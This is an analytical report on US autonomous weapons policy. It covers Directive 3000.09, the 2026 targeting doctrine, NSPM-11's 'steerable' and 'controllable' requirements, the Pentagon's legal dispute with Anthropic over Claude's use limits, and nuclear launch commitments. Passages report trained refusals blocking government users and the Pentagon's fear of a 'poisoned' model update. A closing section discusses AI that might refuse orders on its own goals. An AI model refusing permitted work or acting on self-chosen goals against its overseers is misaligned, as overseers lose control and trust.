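All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that the directive covers must pass hardware and software tests. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary responsible for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary responsible for acquisition joins them for the second.

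Before development, the officials must verify that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Plans for testing must exist, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, the developers must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Operators must have training and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off, and someone must monitor for changes that could cause failures.

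Whether a weapon needs this review depends on how its developers intend the military to use it.

| Intended use | Senior review? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | No | A missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by attacking equipment | No, if it is for local defence against sudden or massed attacks | A gun that shoots down missiles heading for a warship |
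| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or ships by attacking equipment | No | The same gun on a ship with no crew |
| Autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No | Some forms of electronic attack |
| Any other autonomous weapon, including any that selects people as targets | Yes | A drone that searches for enemy soldiers and attacks them |

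As the last row shows, the directive requires extra scrutiny of weapons that select people as targets but does not forbid them. It does not apply to some systems, including mines, unarmed vehicles and autonomous cyber weapons.

The 2023 revision tightened the review in some ways and loosened it in others. An approved weapon may now need approval again if developers substantially change its algorithms, mission or expected targets, an addition Scharre regards as particularly consequential. The department must also document any decision that a weapon is exempt, which makes it harder for one to escape review unnoticed. But the revision also exempted supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and it softened the purpose of testing, which was to "ensure" that a weapon works as expected and is now to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will.

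The 2023 revision also dropped a safeguard for lost communications. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon would not start choosing its own targets if it lost contact. A weapon intended to behave that way would now count as autonomous and normally need senior approval, so the revision replaced a fixed design rule with official discretion.

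Experts disagree about how demanding the review is. CSIS called it "incredibly rigorous", citing as evidence that no organisation in the department had tried to pass it by 2022. Horowitz describes it as a simple checklist of things that any weapon should be able to do. The lack of applicants fits CSIS's account, but developers may instead have lacked weapons that were good enough, or wrongly believed that the rules prohibited them.

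The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need" if any one of four senior officials requests a waiver. The 2012 waiver clause did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 clause lacks that exception, but another paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires lawyers to review these weapons. The testing rules and the duty to allow for human judgment also still apply after a waiver.

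The Congressional Research Service lists three laws that require the defence secretary to inform Congress about autonomous weapons, though none gives Congress a veto. The secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of any waiver. According to AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, a waiver notice must explain the reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last.

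### A rule that many officials misremember

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. In its primer, the Congressional Research Service writes that the directive does not ban them, "contrary to a number of news reports", and CSIS and Horowitz make both points at length. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, Horowitz told reporters that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

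Some officers governed by the directive have believed that US policy requires a human in the loop. The colonel who told reporters in 2021 that he had no authority to take the human out of the loop was "simply wrong", according to CSIS. The directive even exempted the kind of counter-drone defence he worked on from senior review. Two months after his remark, the four-star general in charge of Army Futures Command also said he thought current policy required a human in any decision to use lethal force against a person. The colonel's remark is therefore poor evidence that the department had changed its approach by 2024.

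Horowitz complains that developers avoid autonomy because they fear rules that do not exist. If he is right, American practice has been stricter than the policy requires, and the Pentagon could loosen that practice considerably just by explaining the directive better.

### Weapons that already fire by themselves

The US military has used autonomous weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down targets that move too fast for people to react to. The best-known example is Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the Navy has deployed since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft. An operator normally controls it directly. If more threats approach than a person can handle, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode, and it fires at them by itself. Navy ships in the Red Sea have used it against missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen.

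Two larger systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, also have modes with different degrees of autonomy, according to Scharre. Aegis is a combat system on warships, and Patriot defends against aircraft and missiles from the ground.

Speed matters most in this kind of defence, but a ship's crew still decides when to switch Phalanx to automatic mode. The exemption from review applies only if an operator can stop the weapon.

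Patriot crews made the final decision to fire when they shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, which shows that human approval can be a weak safeguard. Operators have even less influence in a fully automatic mode, because the weapon fires unless someone stops it in time. People who approve a system's recommendations without questioning them are unlikely to do better when the system can fire without their approval.

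Two incidents are too few to show how often supervision fails, but they do show that having an operator present is not enough. The directive partly reflects this. It requires controls that make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, and it requires the services to certify that operators have been properly trained. These rules help a crew that is confused by its equipment more than one that understands the equipment but trusts it too much.

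Supervision may also have become more remote. Under the 2012 text, a supervised weapon could avoid senior review only if it was located with the people it defended. Scharre explains that those people could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. Since 2023, supervisors have been allowed to be elsewhere on a network, where their power to stop the weapon depends on a connection that an enemy will try to break.

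It is less clear whether the United States has autonomous weapons for attack. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that nobody had reported the deployment of an offensive, fully autonomous American weapon, and that a natural reading of the directive is that the military does not currently authorize one. But the department has not directly denied deploying such weapons, and the Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed any. Some projects could produce them later, including Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis.

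### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts that a January 2026 Pentagon memo called for the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. In April the military approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, which sets out how it decides what to attack. The military did not publish the document, but Bloomberg News obtained it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June.

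A new chapter on the future describes an expected move from current human-in-the-loop systems, "in which a human initiates actions", to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns that adversaries' progress and the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

This is a forecast and does not authorize any weapon. Elsewhere, the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, whatever automated tools they use. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions but does not provide them.

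Even so, the forecast matters because of the reason the military gives for it in a document written for its own use. The doctrine suggests that American forces may have to accept complete autonomy because the enemy will be fast, which is the same competitive pressure as in the two-state example. It does not claim that machines will make better decisions than commanders about whom to attack.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. These claims are hard to test because they depend on what counts as a critical decision and as AI. Phalanx selects and fires at incoming missiles in its automatic mode, which contradicts the official if its software counts as AI. The official may have correctly described current practice with newer systems, but no rule in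 the directive would prevent that practice from changing.

On the same day, the Pentagon announced that it was building a network of AI agents to help commanders with battle management and targeting. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that this would keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision. The directive's focus on weapons is a weakness here, because agents that recommend targets to a busy commander could greatly influence an attack without formally selecting a target.

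### Steerable and controllable

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security. The memorandum orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and accuses earlier administrations of slowing them down with "undue bureaucracy". It justifies faster adoption partly by claiming that competitors are using autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight.

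The same memorandum requires every AI system that these agencies adopt to be "steerable" and "controllable". Under its definitions, a system is steerable if people can shape its "internal behavior" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives", and controllable if people can monitor its actions and their results and "take corrective action as needed".

These definitions fit well with the distinction between kinds of autonomy. Steerability excludes goal autonomy, because someone else gives the system its objectives. Controllability excludes independence from a principal, because someone can correct the system. Neither rule requires a human to approve an action before it happens, so an agency could obey both with a weapon that chooses every target by itself.

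The definition of controllability sets no time limit. A commander who reviews an attack the next morning and changes the software has monitored the outcome and taken corrective action, but this does not help the people the weapon hit by mistake. The definition therefore does more to preserve the state's long-term power over its machines than to protect people from individual errors.

The memorandum is clearer about who should hold that power. The government wants the chain of command to be AI's principal, and the memorandum defines that chain as a succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control. The memorandum also seeks to prevent companies from disabling AI that the armed forces depend on, an issue that arose in the Pentagon's contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

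NSPM-11 also rescinds the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum-25 and its associated guidance. That guidance contained the 2024 rule against removing humans from decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The public text of NSPM-11 contains no equivalent rule, although the memorandum provides for a classified annex.

### The update that nobody has published

NSPM-11 required the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. The update had to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum did not specify which parts of the directive should change.

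Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, a week after the memorandum appeared. Gallego (2026) was concerned that a rapid revision could speed up fielding, shorten testing or make it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgment over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he credited the existing directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area and allow for termination. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to the deaths of civilians and friendly forces.

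By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public updated text and no public report that the department had issued one. The department may have missed the deadline or issued an update without announcing it. The law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of a change, but not the public. The department published the 2023 version, so a secret revision would depart from its practice. Such departures do happen, since the targeting doctrine is unpublished even though earlier versions appeared online.

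The department has few people to apply the directive. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a report on the Pentagon's oversight of AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that the division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's plan for responsible AI, but 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were incomplete by April.

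The auditors also surveyed ten officials, each from a different AI project. KJZZ reports that four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and they came from more than 300, so the survey cannot show how common these problems are. Still, it is worrying if people who build military AI do not know whether anyone will monitor it. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that someone is monitoring it for changes that could cause failures.

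### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. He set up a team, Project Agincourt, to prepare it. According to a 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have a first working version of the command by 1 October 2027. Each armed service will form a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

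The announced plans for the command suggest a smaller change in human control than its name does. The memo tasks the command with rapidly building and sustaining "unmanned capabilities" cheap enough to use in large numbers, but unmanned vehicles can still have remote pilots. The command would report through a four-star officer, and the plans give it no permission to bypass human judgment or senior review. It could still weaken human control in practice, because each remotely piloted drone needs a pilot, and a force that buys very large numbers of drones will want each person to supervise more of them.

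National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army has begun to carry out the plan. On 1 October, its acting secretary ordered faster fielding of equipment by fiscal year 2028, including autonomous artillery and other fires, combat vehicles and systems for breaching obstacles. Several of these are very different from systems that shoot down missiles at sea. If the Army wants any of them to select its own targets in an attack, it will need senior approval or a waiver under the 2023 directive. That would test whether the review can stop a weapon that the department's leaders want.

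In 2026 a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Today). But the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for the annual defence authorization act also includes Section 917, which would authorize a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and authority over operational testing. The testing authority deserves particular attention because a command that tests its own weapons has a reason to pass them.

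In early October, only the Senate bill contained Section 917, and it was uncertain whether the final act would include it. Vincent, a reporter for DefenseScoop, writes that the command requires statutory authority. According to the National Law Review, however, the president could create the command without new legislation but would probably need legislation to give it the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants. At the end of November, the project's leaders still planned to consult Congress about these powers by 31 December, which suggests that they did not yet have them. They also wrote that the defence secretary could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not act.

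### Control by command, or a restriction that gives way

One interpretation of this record is that the United States deliberately chooses to control its weapons through command and review. Its main concerns are that a commander decided to use the weapon, that the weapon works as its designers claim, and that its attacks end when and where the commander intended. It is much less concerned with whether a person approves each shot. On this view, the United States still controls a weapon when people monitor its attacks instead of approving them, though the method of control is different. NSPM-11 supports this interpretation because it includes the ideas of steerability and controllability in a memorandum meant mainly to speed up the use of AI.

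A less favourable interpretation is that the United States loosens the restriction whenever it becomes a disadvantage. The Congressional Research Service reports that senior officials have said the country may be forced to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The 2023 revision expanded the exempt classes, the 2026 doctrine foresees complete autonomy because adversaries are making progress, and the president ordered a new revision within three months. Urgent needs, which are common in war, can also justify skipping the senior review.

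The evidence for the second interpretation is strong, but most of it concerns operational autonomy, which the directive never prohibited. The United States can therefore permit more of it without abandoning a principle. No comparable evidence shows that the United States has become willing to field a weapon that sets its own aims or keeps fighting after its commander wants it to stop. Such a weapon would not help it compete with China in the way a faster missile would, because the weapon could ignore orders.

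Competition has also had less effect so far than officials' warnings suggest. Just Security reports that Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator. If that is true, a competitor has already done what officials said might compel the United States to follow. Yet there is no public report that the United States has fielded an offensive weapon of the same kind. The public record does not show whether this is due to restraint, secrecy, or doubts that the technology works.

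Under the first interpretation, control by command works only if the commander understands what the weapon will do, which depends on testing, training and review. A hurried department with seven of the ten posts in its responsible AI division empty is likely to neglect these. Officers could then authorize weapons whose behaviour they cannot predict, even though the chain of command remains intact on paper.

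A new version of Directive 3000.09 would help decide between the two interpretations. If it exempts more weapons from senior review, it will allow more operational autonomy, and the first interpretation could still be correct. If it drops the requirement that a weapon stop or ask for instructions when it cannot stay within its commander's limits, the government will have given up part of its power to direct the weapon.

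## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, one of its own AI suppliers, three months before NSPM-11 was issued. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, would not let the military use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a contract without those limits and excluded Claude from military systems when the company refused. Anthropic sued in two courts and won in one.

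### Two limits that the Pentagon had accepted

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits, Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) adds that the terms allowed weapons development. But they always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

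These limits caused no recorded trouble for a long time. A Pentagon agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to the whole industry by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract to buy AI services.

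The phrase "any lawful use" adds no restrictions to those that already exist. Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, so a vendor that accepts the phrase also accepts the use of its systems in such weapons, subject to the Pentagon's own review. The Pentagon also decides, at least at first, which uses are lawful.

### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The California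 court later observed that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

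The formal designation came on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had also been negotiating the contract. Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days after the date on his memo, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

### Reliability against command

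In its emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic based its argument mainly on Claude's capabilities. It believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended if it were used for mass surveillance. Amodei wrote that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. In his public statement, he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

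The military could test the claim about reliability, and that claim gives a reason to lift the limit once models are good enough. But Anthropic also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This is a political judgment, and it implies that a company should sometimes refuse to supply AI for lawful uses. A company is entitled to refuse a sale for such reasons, but they give it no special authority over how a government uses force.

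The Pentagon's case was about that authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. In a memo, Michael objected that the company's terms would constrain the department beyond what the law requires, and that Anthropic had asked for an approval role in the chain of operational decisions. He later explained that the approval role referred to a December 2025 meeting, where Anthropic's leaders had said that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operations.

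Even so, the telephone call is the Pentagon's best example, since a commander under attack has little time to wait for a supplier's permission. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, makes the argument more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It wants officials who answer to the president and to voters to decide how to fight a war. It argues that a vendor who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk, even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

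This is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to call Anthropic a security threat, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Michael's memo also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a Claude model does not change once the military has installed it and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it before use. The government then argued that its true concern was a future version that Anthropic had secretly "poisoned". Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, replied that many defence IT vendors could tamper with an update.

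The Pentagon could point to one incident, in which an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. It is unclear from the record whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the work or objected to the operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to this use of Claude.

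### What other developers accepted

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI published part of the contract, which allowed the department to use its models for all lawful purposes. The contract also barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy required human control.

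In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon as "safety theater". He had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. But the deal's published clause on autonomous weapons does add little to Directive 3000.09, which already binds the Pentagon. If the Pentagon relaxes the directive, OpenAI's restriction relaxes too.

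Anthropic's limit would have stayed in place until Anthropic agreed to lift it. The two companies' terms on weapons therefore differed most in who could change them. Some people in the industry preferred Anthropic's approach, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

### The contract terms in NSPM-11

In June 2026, NSPM-11 made the Pentagon's position policy for the national security agencies. Its contract terms require that no vendor be able to disable or alter an AI system in use without the government's approval. Agencies may also end a contract over a pattern of conduct contrary to the policy.

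According to the evidence in the California case, Claude already met the rule against disabling or altering a system, because Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it. The rule matters more for a company that runs a model on its own computers, because it can change or withdraw the model at any time. The power to end contracts gives officials an ordinary way to drop a vendor that keeps objecting. If they had used such a power in February, they would have had less need to call Anthropic a security risk.

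Neither term clearly covers a refusal that a company trains into its model before delivery. The memorandum's requirement that AI be "steerable" probably does, because a trained refusal limits the objectives the government can give the system. The appeals court's later decision focused on trained refusals.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so there were two cases. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges considered the financial harm to one company less serious than having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

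Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August and decided nearly every claim in Anthropic's favour. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public. She also held that a supplier who openly insists on its contract terms is not an "adversary" under the law, which concerns those who might sabotage or subvert a system. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

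On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law behind this designation, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns a supplier's actions, not its motives.

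| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does Anthropic's conduct qualify? | No | Yes |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedures the Pentagon skipped | The omissions mattered | The omissions were harmless |
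| Effect | Blocks the wider measures against Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) says that the appeals court distinguished Lin's reasoning without rejecting it. That is true of the statutes, which are worded differently. But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted, and the difference in wording can't explain that disagreement.

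Lin treated Anthropic's limits as purely contractual. But according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training" and that trained restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

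The California record describes one case of refusal. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The case shows that training can block a government user, but it is weak evidence that a version built for the military would fail in combat. The Pentagon could test for such refusals, though no test covers every situation.

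Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. Her objection is persuasive, because most software makers decide what their products will not do, and the majority's test does not require a bad motive. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, saying the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor.

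Anthropic filed that request on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then.

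The litigation is about procurement and free speech. Neither ruling settles whether the military may let a language model choose targets, or whether Claude could do so reliably. Lin's ruling also leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put its limits back into a contract.

### What the Pentagon wanted

The blacklisting is poor evidence of what the Pentagon thinks about autonomous weapons. If Lin is right, the Pentagon did it to punish a critic. The demand for "any lawful use" is better evidence, because the Pentagon made it months before the dispute became public and then applied it to every AI vendor.

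This demand could mean that the Pentagon wanted to be free to field autonomous weapons. It had worked under Anthropic's limits since 2024, and by the time it blacklisted the company, the two sides disagreed about little besides those two limits. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, approved in April, says that American forces may come to need completely autonomous systems. Katsas's example of a defence system that might "fail to engage" also suggests that he, at least, could imagine Claude supporting a weapon.

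However, the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either barred purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, Anthropic's limits would have hardly constrained the Pentagon in the short term, and it fought them because a supplier had set them. This would explain why it resisted the limit on surveillance as firmly as the one on autonomous weapons, and why it signed a contract with OpenAI that restricts autonomous weapons but leaves the Pentagon in charge of the restriction.

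The Pentagon's desire to control the limit thus explains more of the record than a plan to build a particular weapon. But its statement describes its present intentions, and control of the limit includes the power to remove it later. A government that wanted only to keep its options open would have behaved the same way. In practice, the limit on operational autonomy now depends on the Pentagon's own rules, which it can loosen without asking a supplier.

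Limits set by a private company were a weak restriction on the Pentagon even before the courts became involved, because the Pentagon found another developer within hours. Such limits can bind a state only if every capable supplier insists on them, and each supplier can win business by dropping them.

The dispute provides clearer evidence about AI that does not take orders. When Claude refuses a customer's task because Anthropic trained it to, it is still under human direction, but Anthropic's rather than the customer's. The Pentagon and Anthropic were in effect competing over who would direct Claude, and the Pentagon treated even this limited disobedience as a security risk. It would have far more reason to object to an AI that refused orders because of goals it had chosen itself.

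An AI that does whatever the chain of command asks removes a protection for everyone else. A human officer can refuse an unlawful order, and a would-be dictator has to worry that many will. The word "lawful" in the Pentagon's contracts is supposed to provide that protection, but the officials who give the orders are also the first to judge whether they are lawful.

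## Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons in international talks

The Pentagon could replace a supplier that set limits on its AI, but dropping limits agreed with rival powers would be harder, because the rivals might then drop theirs. Governments have discussed two such limits. One would keep humans in charge of launching nuclear weapons, and several nuclear powers have promised to observe it. The other would restrict conventional weapons that choose their own targets, but 128 states agreed in November 2026 only to keep working on the subject for two more years.

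### Promises about nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included the commitment in its own account of the meeting. They signed no treaty and did not define "human control".

The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, in a paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to keeping humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because an AI that warns a president of incoming missiles could influence the decision as much as one that sends the launch order. But the three governments did not list the critical actions.

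In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that "positive human actions" must carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This provision has mattered more since June 2026, when NSPM-11 rescinded the guidance that contained the White House's rule on the subject. A president acting alone can cancel a predecessor's memorandum but cannot repeal a statute. Still, the provision is a statement of policy and sets no penalty for ignoring it.

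In December 2025, a year after the Lima meeting, the three Western powers voted against a UN resolution that made a similar demand. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems" until nuclear weapons are totally eliminated. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against it, but China did not.

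| Commitment | What humans are to control | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| US and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement by two leaders |
| US defence authorization act, fiscal 2025 | The execution of the president's decision | Policy set out in a statute, without a penalty |
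| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Not binding, and opposed by the US, Britain, France and Russia |

A government could vote against the resolution and still intend to keep humans in control of the launch decision. The resolution covers satellites, radars and communications links as well as the person who gives the order, and automation is useful in many of these systems. Its reference to eliminating nuclear weapons may also have put off states that plan to keep theirs. But the vote does show that these governments prefer a promise they can word and interpret themselves.

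### What is known about Perimeter

Russia joined neither the Western promise nor the statement by Biden and Xi. It also inherited Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating if a nuclear attack cut off or killed the country's leaders.

Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from people who worked on it and researchers who interviewed them. Bruce Blair, an American nuclear analyst, described the system publicly in 1993. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had helped develop it, later gave a fuller account. If the system's conditions for retaliation were met, a small crew in a deep bunker would launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. By this account, the Soviet military tested the rockets in 1984 and put the system into service the next year. Soviet planners also considered a version that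 needed no crew, but rejected it.

In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. He had a reason to say so whether or not it worked, since the system helps deter an attack only if enemies believe it works.

The existence of the command rockets is the best-established part of this history. It is less certain how much freedom the crew had to refuse, and there is no reliable public account of what Russia has changed since the Soviet period. Calling Perimeter a fully automatic "doomsday machine" therefore goes beyond the evidence. If Yarynich was right, the Soviet Union kept people in the system despite an unusually strong reason to remove them.

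Yarynich also argued that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that the country could still retaliate if the attack was real. Without the system, he might feel he had to launch at once.

Perimeter also shows how vague the promise of human control is. A leader who switches on such a system has decided to retaliate if certain things happen. Even the crewless version could be said to have left the decision to a person if, as James Baker thinks, a human is in the loop whenever a human chose to deploy the machine. Anders Fogh Rasmussen's view implies that it did not, and the 2024 statement doesn't settle which of them is right.

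### Why nobody can check the promise

The Lima statement does not provide for inspections, and nuclear powers would have good reason to refuse them. An inspector who learned how a launch order travels from the president to a missile would also learn how an enemy might block or forge it. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether a launch requires a person to act. Even an inspector with full access would learn only what the software did on the day of the inspection, and it could be changed afterward.

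Outsiders can read a state's published laws and doctrine, and sometimes talk to its former officers. This can be slow, as with Perimeter, where the most detailed accounts came out after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The promise may hold anyway, because leaders want to keep the power to decide on a launch. A president who let a machine make that decision would give up his most important military power and gain little, as long as some of his missiles could survive a first strike. The main danger is that he formally makes the decision but relies on an AI's warning that he has no time to question. The Lima statement does not address this danger, although the 2022 promise partly does.

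### A convention that works by consensus

Governments have discussed autonomous conventional weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its rules on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in separate protocols, and campaigners want a new protocol for autonomous weapons.

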